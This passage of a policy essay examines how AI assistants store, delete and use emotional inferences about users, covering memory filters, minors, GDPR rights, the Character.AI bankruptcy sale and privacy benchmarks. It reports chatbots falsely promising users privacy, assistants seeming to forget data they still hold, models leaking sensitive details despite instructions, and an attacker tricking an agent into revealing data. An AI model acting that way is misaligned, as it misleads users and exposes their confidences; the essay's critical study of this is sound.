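| Candidate note | Would it enter the profile? |
|---|---|
| "I can't face work again" | No, it describes a moment |
| "User is anxious about work" | No, she never said it |
| "I've always been a worrier" | Yes |
| "Remember that audits stress me out" | Yes |
| "My partner is depressed" | No, it is about someone else |
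| "My family would be better off without me" | Probably not |

This would stop "was upset on Tuesday" from becoming "is an anxious person" and would exclude guesses about Petra's partner. But the last row is what Tomas wrote on the Sunday before he asked about sleeping tablets, so a safety note would have to be handled separately.

Another weakness of the rule is that people in a low mood often speak in permanent terms. If Petra types "I've always been useless at my job" after a bad day, that would count as an explicitly stated, lasting fact about her, so the rule would allow Jarvis to store it. Only an explicit correction can replace a record in Jarvis, so the statement could remain there for years after her mood has passed.

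Xu and colleagues' design, FENCE, would catch that sentence because it filters by subject. It has 15 categories, all protected by default, including "emotionally vulnerable disclosure" and "negative self-image". If a message falls into a protected category, the whole conversation stays out of memory unless the user decides otherwise. This amounts to an opt-in for each subject. The best model they tested found 94% of the labels given by at least two of three researchers, but about a third of the labels it assigned lacked that agreement. Most of those mistakes would only reduce personalisation. But one participant pointed out that a single sensitive remark could exclude a chat containing months of unrelated work.

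Opt-in and explicit requests to remember would work better together. An assistant could leave feelings out of the profile by default unless the user says "remember this". Users who want more could opt in to having it store inferences too.

Either gate controls only what enters its own store, so an assistant that can search old chats can still infer that Petra dreads work. Jarvis keeps records of past tasks separately, and in its memory test it retained what both speakers had said. It recalled earlier conversations far better than a rival system did, but the test didn't measure whether the gate kept out what it should.

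### When the user is 15

A default of "off" matters more for minors, because they have less experience of what a company might do with what they confide. The EU KIDS Act would set that default for most information from a minor's earlier conversations, with an exception for safety. It leaves open who should be able to turn on the storage of inferences about emotions.

For children, the traditional answer is parental consent. In the United States, companies need it before collecting personal data online from children under 13. Under the GDPR, young people can consent for themselves to online services at 16, though member states may lower the age to 13. But a parent who agrees to a record of a 15-year-old's moods is giving away the teenager's private information, and that parent may be the person the teenager is upset about.

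Requiring both the teenager and a parent to agree, and letting either withdraw consent, would be safer. A teenager whose parent refuses would lose some personalisation but could still get help in each conversation. Safety notes would follow separate rules.

Consent to storage shouldn't give parents access to the notes. A teenager who expects a parent to read a note like "Seems lonely since the divorce" will stop mentioning the loneliness. The parental controls OpenAI launched in September 2025 let a parent turn off memory on a linked account without showing the parent the teenager's chats. An alert about serious danger is different because a parent can learn from it that a child needs help without seeing months of notes about the child's moods.

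All of this requires the company to know who is under 18, and its guesses will sometimes be wrong. When it is unsure of a user's age, it should treat them as a minor for emotional notes. An adult mistaken for a minor has to prove their age to get a feature they asked for, but a child mistaken for an adult could, with one careless click, let the software build an emotional profile of them.

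## Can a stored emotional inference be seen, corrected and deleted?

People may object to stored notes about their feelings, whether they agreed to them and later changed their minds or were never asked. Suppose Petra asks ChatGPT on four Sunday evenings in October how adults make new friends. She never mentions loneliness, but the assistant saves the note "User has been feeling lonely." In November she finds the note and wants to delete it.

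A user can delete a saved note in a few clicks, but the emotional inference behind it is much harder to delete because ChatGPT may store that inference, or the material for making it, in eight places.

### Where the loneliness is

| Place | Can Petra see it? | Can she remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Yes, in her settings | Yes |
| Memory summary | Only in part | Yes, but ChatGPT may infer it again from her chats |
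| Original chats | Yes | Yes, one whole chat at a time |
| Search index | No | Not directly |
| Files and connected apps, such as Gmail | Yes | Yes, by deleting the file or disconnecting the app |
| Logs | No | No, she has to wait |
| Safety summary | No | No |
| Models trained on her chats | No | No, but she can opt out of future training |

Several of the controls do less than their names suggest. Deleting a saved memory leaves the chats, and deleting a chat may leave the saved memory. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a subject but doesn't delete the source. That may suit someone who is tired of reminders about a bereavement. For Petra it could be worse than having no such control, because the information might still influence replies without a remark to alert her to it.

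The memory summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a personalised reply can also be incomplete. ChatGPT may therefore have a record of Petra's loneliness even if the summary doesn't mention it. Choosing "Delete and turn off memory" would clear the remembered information shown in the summary, but it would also delete the note about her nut allergy and leave her old chats in place.

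The search index is harder to inspect. Software that searches old chats by meaning commonly converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A question about weekend plans might then retrieve her questions about making friends. A developer can delete a chat's embeddings along with the chat if the system records which chat each one came from, but OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT handles this. Zweifel-Keegan warns that embeddings can leave personal information deep in a system, where it is hard to delete. He adds that developers may log the hidden steps in which a chatbot looks up information about the user. Such a log could contain the loneliness note even if no reply mentioned it.

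OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. When Petra deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company will permanently delete the chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

To remove Petra's chat from a trained model, a company can retrain the model without it, which is expensive, or adjust the model to weaken the chat's influence. Both are forms of *machine unlearning*. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, points out that people may still be able to extract the data after such an adjustment. But a model trained on millions of chats is unlikely to reveal one person's loneliness, so this is probably the least serious of Petra's problems.

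Claude's controls are simpler. Anthropic says everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics, and users can read, edit or delete each one. The tests with invented users described earlier support this, since Claude's memory page showed the same share of details as Claude recalled when asked. If Petra pauses Claude's memory, conversations she has during the pause won't enter it later. If she turns off storage of sensitive topics, Claude also removes the sensitive items already saved, though loneliness may not count as sensitive.

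Claude's controls have become worse in one respect, because deleting a chat no longer removes the memories Claude made from it. In the older version, which some business customers still have, Claude revised its summary within 24 hours of a deletion. Evidently, a large company can make deleting a chat also remove what its assistant stored from it.

### Why the conclusion comes back

If Petra deletes ChatGPT's inference that she is lonely, ChatGPT can make it again, because the four chats it came from are still there. If she had told ChatGPT her door code, deleting every copy would be enough, because nobody can work out a door code from her recipes.

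Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such evidence reveals in *MemCut*. They built 456 secrets into long invented conversations. In one, a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. At least one message stated each secret outright, and about eight others supported it without stating it. For example, a contract named the firm and a filing named its owner. No single supporting message was enough to reveal the secret.

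The researchers deleted the statement and everything the memory system had derived from it. They then gave a language model the surviving evidence and a multiple-choice question. The model still identified the secret in 85% to 99% of cases across five memory designs and four models. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the rate fell to between 39% and 76%. The main weakness was the search for messages to delete. It favoured messages that resembled the user's request and missed evidence about the same people that was worded differently.

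The assistants appeared to have forgotten some information that was still stored. When they had to search for the evidence themselves, they answered correctly in only 4% to 33% of cases after the extra deletions. If Petra checks by asking "Do you think I'm lonely?", a reassuring answer may mean only that the search missed the relevant chats.

Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to be recoverable, so their rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary accounts. But a mood is in one way harder to delete than their secrets. Removing two to five well-chosen messages was enough to make any of the secrets impossible to derive, whereas if Petra deletes one of her Sunday chats, the other three still support the same conclusion about her mood.

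### Following a note to its origins

One remedy is to record where each note and reply came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that research on deletion has dealt almost entirely with trained models and has neglected how a deletion should spread through an assistant's memory. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, is an attempt to fill that gap. It records which earlier messages the model received before writing each reply. When the user deletes a message m, the software deletes everything that depends on it:

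Dep(m) = m, plus Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that the model wrote after receiving m

Suppose Petra had typed "I'm lonely", and ChatGPT had suggested a running club in response and later recommended shoes for it. Deleting her message would also delete both replies, although the one about shoes never mentions her feelings.

In one test, Ohrimenko gave chatbots ten facts about an invented person, asked them to forget one, and then asked about it. Two OpenAI models with a standard memory still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. With DeLLM, they answered correctly 2.5% of the time, close to their rate when guessing. They still answered questions about the other facts correctly. In another test, one of the ordinary chatbots got better at recalling facts after being asked to forget them, possibly because the request had repeated them.

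Strict deletion can remove too much. If a memory summary goes into every chat, every later reply depends on it and would have to be deleted too. DeLLM reduces this problem by giving the model only the few earlier messages most relevant to each question. But DeLLM doesn't track links between a user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" would leave "I usually run next to river Seine" in place.

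Summaries need the same treatment. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a system an invented code, let it copy the code into a summary, and then deleted the original record. One direct question recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases, but never in matching systems that hadn't received it. When the code's parts remained in separate records with a public rule for joining them, models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the software also removed every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. The test conditions made this fix easier, because the summaries were word-for-word copies and the system had a complete record of their origins.

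These methods trace a message to what the software derived from it. Petra needs to go the other way, from a conclusion to the chats behind it, and the same records would help her. Beside "User has been feeling lonely", the assistant could list the four chats and offer either to delete them or to stop using them to infer her mood. She may well prefer to keep them, since they contain the advice about making friends.

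### A list of things not to infer

The assistant could also keep a list of conclusions it must not draw again. But the obvious entry, "Do not infer that this user is lonely", is still a stored note about Petra's loneliness, and it reveals more than the original because it also shows that she minds the inference.

Saleh and colleagues tested a partial way around this paradox. When they deleted an item, the system stored a scrambled fingerprint of it, made with a secret key, and compared each proposed new note with the fingerprint. This blocked exact copies, which made a difference for one of the models. That model repeated a recovered code in a later session in all 76 cases when it could write the code back into memory, and in 64 when it couldn't. But the filter didn't remove copies already in memory, and it couldn't detect rewordings, so a fingerprint of "lonely" wouldn't block "isolated".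 A filter that recognised every rewording would need some representation of the deleted note's meaning, which would recreate the paradox.

A broader rule, such as "Don't draw conclusions about this user's moods", would reveal little about Petra, especially if it applied to everyone by default. FENCE, the filter designed by Xu and colleagues, protects every category by default, so an observer learns nothing about a user from seeing that a category is protected. If users had to switch on protection one category at a time, a tick beside "emotionally vulnerable disclosure" would reveal something about them. The rule would also have to cover inferences the assistant makes while searching old chats.

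### Rights to see, correct and erase

The GDPR gives Petra the right to access the personal data a company holds about her, even if its settings page doesn't display it. The company normally has a month to reply. Since inferences are personal data, the reply should include the loneliness note and any copy in a log or safety summary that the company can still link to her. The company must also explain why it holds the data. Her right to take data to a competitor covers only data she provided.

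A user can demand erasure if, for example, she withdraws the consent the company relied on or the company no longer needs the data. The company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep it.

The GDPR doesn't expressly address whether a company that erases an inference must also stop its software from drawing it again. But if consent was the legal basis and Petra has withdrawn it, a new note would have no legal basis. A company that deletes the note in November and stores the same conclusion in December would then be breaking the law, even if it had fully carried out her first request.

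The right to rectification covers wrong data, and Loomba and Leong point out that this can include an assistant's mistaken memory. California has a similar right, and its regulations let a business delete a disputed item instead of correcting it if the deletion doesn't harm the consumer, which would suit Petra well.

### "I'm not lonely"

Suppose Petra replies that she isn't lonely, and was asking about friendship for her sister. In *Nowak*, the case about an examiner's comments, the EU Court of Justice also held that a candidate couldn't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, because the answers were meant to show what he knew on the day, including his mistakes. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they didn't properly record the examiner's assessment.

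The Court judged accuracy by the purpose for which the data was collected. The note "User has been feeling lonely" exists to inform the assistant about how Petra feels, so it is wrong for that purpose if she isn't lonely. A company could argue that there is nothing to correct because the note accurately records what its software concluded, but that argument is weak because the note, unlike an examiner's comments, doesn't exist to record an assessment.

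If a user disputes a stored note that she is lonely, nobody can measure her loneliness to settle the matter. The software might be right, and she might be denying it out of embarrassment. For an ordinary note, the company should still accept her word, because the note is supposed to help her and losing it does little harm. Deleting the note is usually better than replacing it with "User says she is not lonely", since the replacement could lead the assistant to raise the subject in every later chat.

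Safety notes are harder to correct. If Tomas says on Monday that Sunday's message was a joke, he may be telling the truth, but someone in danger might say the same. The GDPR lets people complete a record with their own statement, so the safety note could contain his Sunday message and his Monday explanation, both dated.

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. They proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance, including those that damage privacy or reputation. A company would have to explain why its data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge unreasonable inferences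 afterwards.

This proposal, which isn't law, would require a company to have evidence that questions about making friends are a reliable sign of loneliness. Few companies could supply it, because language models often disagree with writers about the writers' own emotions. If the inference were reasonable in general but wrong about Petra, the proposal would help her less, and she would still need a way to remove the inference.

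### When a court forbids deletion

Even when a company's deletion feature works, a court can order the company to keep the data. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems. On 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered even supposedly temporary chats.

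OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. If a free user confided in ChatGPT that June and deleted the chat that night, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. The company called the demand an overreach and asked the court to reconsider. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court refused because it thought it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate.

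The two sides eventually agreed to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the general duty to save newly deleted logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue saving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains. That October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

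In January 2026 the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions against the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversation logs, among other things.

A company can't promise that it will always be able to delete a user's data, because a court could order it to keep the data. But a court can preserve only data that still exists. If the company erased a note about someone's loneliness in March, an order in May could not bring it back.

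### Should notes expire, or should users have to delete them?

Deletion on request works best for facts that stay true and that users remember disclosing. A mood passes, and the user may not know that the assistant has a note about it. ChatGPT writes most of its notes without being asked, though *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* quotes an OpenAI FAQ from around February 2026 that assured users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

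Most participants in Xu and colleagues' study didn't find the memory settings without help. Two of them deleted the conversation instead, which in today's ChatGPT or Claude can leave the saved memory in place. One participant deleted both the memories and the conversation and still wasn't sure that the AI had lost access to the content.

An invented example shows how much difference automatic expiry could make. Suppose 100 users each go through a low period of 14 days, and an assistant stores a note about it on the first day. If 20 users delete their notes at once and the other 80 never do, the total time for which notes are out of date in the first year is:

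80 × (365 − 14) = 28,080 days

If every note expires after 30 days and nobody deletes anything, the total is:

100 × (30 − 14) = 1,600 days

Expiry removes about 94% of the time that notes spend out of date, without anyone having to open a settings page. The assumption that a fifth of users would delete their notes is probably generous, since most people never look at them.

Expiry will fail if the assistant can renew a note by itself. It could keep drawing the same conclusion from October's chats, and so keep "User has been feeling lonely" in storage for years. The time limit should therefore run from the date of Petra's own messages and apply to those messages as well as the note. After 30 days, the assistant could still search an old chat for the name of a running club, but it couldn't use that chat to infer how she feels now. This rule would be imperfect, because a model that reads the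 chat to find the club also receives everything else in it. But it would prevent most repeat inferences without making her delete chats she wants to keep.

How long a note should be kept depends on what it is for. FENCE deletes protected conversations after 24 hours by default, and users can extend this to three days or a week. That is too short for someone who wants the assistant to ask next month how the running club is going. A year is much too long to keep a note about a mood. Thirty days seems a reasonable default for inferences, and users who track their moods or live with long-term depression could choose a longer period. An instruction such as "Please don't bring up my son unless I do" should last until the user withdraws it.

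Assistants need to offer deletion on request as well as automatic expiry, because someone may confide something at night and want it gone by morning. If that person types "Forget what I told you last night", the assistant should delete the message, the notes it made from it and the replies that depended on it. It should then list what it has deleted, what remains in the logs, and the date the last copy will be deleted.

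## Which uses of stored emotional inferences should be forbidden?

A company can use a note about someone's mood in many ways before the note expires or the user deletes it. A *use limitation* is a rule that data kept for one purpose may not be used for others. A bankruptcy in Delaware is now testing what happens to intimate conversations when there is no clear use limitation.

### The sale of Character.AI

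Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell all or nearly all of its assets free of others' claims. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists among those assets the chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats are with "therapist" characters, about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The assets also include risk scores that the company gave to flagged users. If any of these scores measure the risk of suicide, they are stored emotional inferences of the most sensitive kind.

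Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. When a user asked whether conversations would be shared, the chatbot replied, "Not without your explicit permission." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a therapist character promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

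The company's privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July while looking for a buyer.

A vague privacy policy can help a bankrupt company sell personal information, because US bankruptcy law restricts such sales mainly when the company's policy forbids passing the information to outsiders. The sale must then either be consistent with the policy or be reviewed by a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. Character Technologies argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company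 to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The US Trustee nevertheless appointed one on 18 November.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first bidder for the app and its data, was formed one day before Character Technologies selected it. TechCrunch reported its bid as $10 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. On 24 November the judge accepted the company as lead bidder on condition that its backer be named. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

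Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts will be transferred. The court has not yet approved the sale and will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

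### Rules that would have settled it

The sale contract leaves users' protection largely to the court. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the seller's privacy promises lapse when the sale closes. The version signed in November also requires a court order that lets the chats move without anyone's further consent and imposes no duties on the buyer beyond those the buyer has accepted.

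The attorneys general say the buyer could therefore ignore the old privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and resell the data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Smalley in October, before the contract was public, that a buyer would have to follow the old policy unless users agreed to a change. Users shouldn't have to wait for a judge to decide whether the old policy still applies.

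A law could have required anyone who buys personal data to keep every promise made about it, including what the product itself told users about privacy. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Companies would reasonably object to being bound by everything a fictional character says, but a user who asks whether a chat is private wants a true answer, even during a role play. Under this rule, the promise "not without your explicit permission" would have required each user to opt in to the transfer.

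The company's best argument against an opt-in is continuity. People who talk to a character every day would be upset to lose it because they missed an email. That argument does not cover people who have stopped using the app. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide and more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if every active user were American, the share of US accounts with nobody using them would be about:

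(21 − 12) / 21 ≈ 43%

The true share is probably higher, because many active users live elsewhere, though some people will have several accounts. A rule could let active accounts move to a new operator, with notice and a chance to refuse, and require the company to delete dormant ones unless their owners opted in. It could also require the company to delete old risk scores, since a new operator may need to know who was in danger last week but not who was in danger two years ago.

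Creditors would lose some money under such a rule. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per US account and also pays for the app, the brand and the AI models, so the chats from each dormant account can't be worth much.

The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, shows that few users protect their data when it is left to them. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that about 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts since the case began. That is roughly one in eight of its 15 million customers, despite heavy publicity. The ombudsman's recommendations included opt-in consent, but the court approved the $305 million sale without it.

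Seventeen states and Washington, D.C. accepted that sale partly because the buyer was arguably an affiliate of 23andMe and no data would physically move, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). The buyer had also pledged extra privacy protections. But if someone buys the company that holds Petra's notes, it doesn't matter to her whether the files move to another server. A rule on transfers should therefore apply whenever someone new gains control of the data.

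### Which uses to forbid

Selling a note is only one way to use it for a purpose the user never had in mind. The table gives rules for the main ones.

| Use of a stored emotional inference | Proposed rule | What would remain legal |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Ban on using it to choose, time or word an advertisement | Blocking advertisements at the user's request |
| Pricing | Ban | Discounts the user applies for |
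| Increasing time spent | Ban | Check-ins the user has asked for |
| Training models | Separate opt-in | Research on examples people have donated |
| Employers and insurers | Ban on receiving or using it, even with consent | Ordinary medical assessments |
| Police | Disclosure only under a warrant or in an emergency | The same |
| New owner | Notice and a right to refuse, with an opt-in for dormant accounts | Deleting everything before the sale |

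### Advertising

Meta and OpenAI both use conversations to select advertisements. When Meta announced this practice in October 2025, it gave the example of someone who chats with its AI about hiking and later sees advertisements for boots. Meta excluded several sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but it did not list feelings, so the exclusion might not cover a message such as "I can't face work again".

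OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States in February 2026. It said it would match ads to the current conversation and, for users who have personalised advertising turned on, to past chats. It promised that advertisers wouldn't see conversations or memories, that under-18s wouldn't see ads, and that no ads would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

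Withholding notes from advertisers protects confidentiality but doesn't prevent exploitation, because OpenAI can select the audience itself. The restriction on sensitive subjects doesn't prevent it either, because it concerns where an advertisement appears. Suppose Petra writes one night that she dreads work and sees no advertisement, then asks for a soup recipe the next morning and sees one for a personal loan. The restriction allows this placement. To protect her, it would have to cover the information used to choose the advertisement.

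The best argument for emotional targeting is that it can help people. Someone who is lonely may be glad to learn about a local choir, and advertising pays for assistants that many users couldn't otherwise afford. But a company can sell advertisements next to a question about choirs without storing anything about the user's mood. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising, a simpler policy, but one that requires another source of income.

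A ban should still allow uses that protect the user. If Petra asks not to see gambling advertisements when she is low, the software should be able to use her request to block them. The ban would also need to cover outside buyers of the data. The Consumer Federation of America warned the court in the Character.AI case that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats, as Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard*.

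### Pricing

Companies already adjust prices using personal data. In January 2025 the FTC reported that pricing firms could draw on details as small as a shopper's mouse movements or the items left in an online basket. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. No public evidence shows that any company sets prices using an assistant's stored inferences about users' emotions, so banning the practice now would cost companies little.

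Suppose Petra's father is dying and her assistant helps her book a flight home. A seller who knew how frightened she was could charge €400 for a €250 seat, and she would probably pay. The notice New York requires would tell her that the price was personalized, but not that her fear had raised it, and she would still need the seat.

Economists defend personal pricing because it can let a seller charge poorer customers less and serve people who would otherwise go without. To do this, the seller needs to know what customers can afford, but a customer's fear or grief mostly shows how urgently they need something. Airlines that want to help bereaved customers can offer a reduced fare that customers apply for.

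### Keeping people talking

Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the app, according to the US Trustee's filing. Nobody has shown that the company used emotional profiles to achieve this. But a company could use a stored note such as "Lonely on Sundays" to decide when to send a notification, and the evidence from companion apps suggests that some firms would have a financial reason to do so.

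OpenAI has said it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Other companies could reply that people come back to a product because it helps them, and that a message to Tomas a week after he wrote about suicide also brings him back. The purpose of such a message determines whether it is support or an attempt to increase use. A check-in that he has agreed to is part of his support, and the company should be content if he answers "I'm fine, thanks" and closes the app. If the company counts that answer as a failure, it is using his loneliness to increase its traffic.

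Regulators could enforce this by examining the records of product experiments. When a company tests two notifications against each other, its staff must decide which number will determine the winner. If a test used loneliness notes and chose the version with longer sessions as the winner, that would be strong evidence of a violation.

### Training

Training a model on emotional notes can defeat the purpose of deleting them, because the company can keep a model that learned from them. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions. According to Jones, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company trained its models on children's emotional disclosures and concealed this.

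Training on real messages from people in crisis should help a model recognise a crisis, and invented conversations may leave out the indirect hints that assistants often miss. This is a reason to allow such training when users separately opt in, rather than ban it. Companies should prefer the messages themselves to the notes, because a model trained on notes such as "User is anxious about work" also learns any mistakes in them.

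After a breach, a company may have to destroy models or algorithms as well as the data behind them. Jones describes two cases in which the FTC ordered this, one involving children's data from a weight-loss program and the other biometric data from a photo app. The attorneys general cite such orders in the Character.AI case and want models trained on certain sensitive data left out of the sale. To exclude those models, a court would need to know which data each model was trained on. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of this.

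### Employers, insurers and the police

An employer that pays for a business version of an assistant can often obtain its staff's conversations, so a stored note that an employee dreads work could reach the person causing that dread. The case for giving employers such information is strongest in jobs where other people's lives are at stake. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden from the airline that doctors had declared him unfit to work.

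However, those findings came from doctors' examinations. Software that screens for something so rare would flag many safe pilots for each dangerous one. Pilots would also quickly learn not to confide in an assistant that might otherwise have encouraged them to see a doctor. Airlines can require proper medical checks instead.

Insurers have a reason to identify high-risk applicants, because prices rise for everyone if people who know they are at high risk buy more cover and the insurer can't tell who they are. But an insurer can ask applicants about their health and check their medical records with permission, so it doesn't need a chatbot's guess, which the applicant may never have seen.

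For both groups, consent is a poor safeguard because an employer or insurer can make it a condition of the job or policy. The United States recognised this problem in a 2008 law that bars health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic data against them, though it doesn't cover life insurance. A similar rule for emotional inferences would bind employers and insurers as well as the company that stores the inferences.

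No privacy policy can block a valid warrant, but a company can refuse to hand over stored notes without one. It can also delete notes on schedule and label each note as the software's inference, so that nobody mistakes "User is furious with his manager" for something the user said. Emergencies need an exception to the warrant requirement, but an officer looking for someone in danger should receive the person's actual words, which are better evidence than a summary.

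A ban on secondary uses should not let companies hide evidence from courts or bereaved parents. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said she had not been allowed to see his final words because the company claimed they were "trade secrets".

### Do assistants keep information where it belongs?

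Even if a company follows all these rules, its assistant could break them by accident. Suppose Petra asks for an email to her manager about moving a meeting, and the draft explains that she has been anxious lately. Her employer would learn this from the email, with no advertiser or data broker involved.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests whether models reveal personal details only where they are appropriate. It gives models tasks, such as writing to a particular recipient, for invented users with more than 100 personal details each. The same detail can be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, a diagnosis belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord, so a model can't pass by treating some facts as always secret. The test counts both the inappropriate details a model reveals and the necessary ones it includes.

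In the worst case, a model revealed 69% of the details inappropriately. GPT-5 leaked only 0.1% on a single task, but after 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6% of the details at least once. Running each prompt five times raised that share to 25.1%, because the model revealed different details on different attempts.

Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing, and when a model leaked less, it often left out information the task required. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may leak less. But leaks build up with use, so a company that tests each task only once would miss most of the problem even in a better model.

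Models may also recognise a rule and fail to apply it. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao and colleagues asked models whether sharing a piece of information would be appropriate, then had them carry out the task as agents. Models that answered the question well still leaked sensitive information, GPT-4 in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. An assistant's answers about a use limitation therefore can't show that it follows the limitation.

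### Separate stores and private devices

Developers can enforce some limits by withholding notes from the model, since it can't reveal what it never receives. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google put a filter between the user's data and the assistant. Without seeing messages from outsiders, the filter selected the details a task required and passed on only those. When an attacker tried to trick an ordinary Gemini agent into revealing more, the share of data it protected fell from 94% to 45%. With the filter, the agent protected 97%.

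Emotional notes could be kept in a separate store that software can read only for a stated purpose. The store would return nothing when a user asks for help with an email, because the purpose is drafting, but it would return her notes if she asked how her month has been. It would also log each request, so an inspector could see whether advertising software had ever tried to read the notes. There is a precedent in US health privacy law, which gives psychotherapists' notes extra protection only if they are kept separate from the rest of the patient's record.

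The weakness of this arrangement is that the company writes the list of purposes, and a purpose like "improving your experience" could cover nearly anything. Purposes would have to be as narrow as "adjust the tone of a reply when the user has raised the subject".

Keeping the notes on Petra's phone would give her more control, because a company that doesn't hold them can't give them to an insurer or sell them in bankruptcy. Large models still need servers, but Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is one attempt to offer similar protection for data processed there. Apple says its servers delete a user's data after answering the request, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software.

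Storing the notes on her device doesn't stop the assistant from using them against her, though. A program on her phone could read "Anxious about money" and pick the loan advertisement without sending the note anywhere, and the company could still truthfully claim that her data never left the device. Her partner, or a police officer with a warrant, might also be able to open the phone. Local storage protects her well against disclosure and transfer, but poorly against advertising or attempts to keep her talking.

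### Catching a company in the act

People outside a company can detect some violations. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle allegations by California's attorney general. *AG Chronicles July 2025* (2025) reports that the allegations included a breach of the purpose-limitation rule in the state's privacy law. Healthline had allegedly shared with advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. Investigators can detect that kind of sharing because a web page sends the data through the reader's own browser.

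Outsiders can't intercept a note that an assistant uses only internally, but auditors can look for its effects. They could create two sets of accounts with the same age, location and interests, use the first set to express money worries over several weeks, and then ask for recipes on both. If the first set saw more loan advertisements, something about those conversations must have influenced the selection. A regulator could feasibly collect enough advertisements to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. By the same calculation as for a dependence trial, this would take about 3,800 per group, and somewhat more because advertisements shown to the same account aren't independent.

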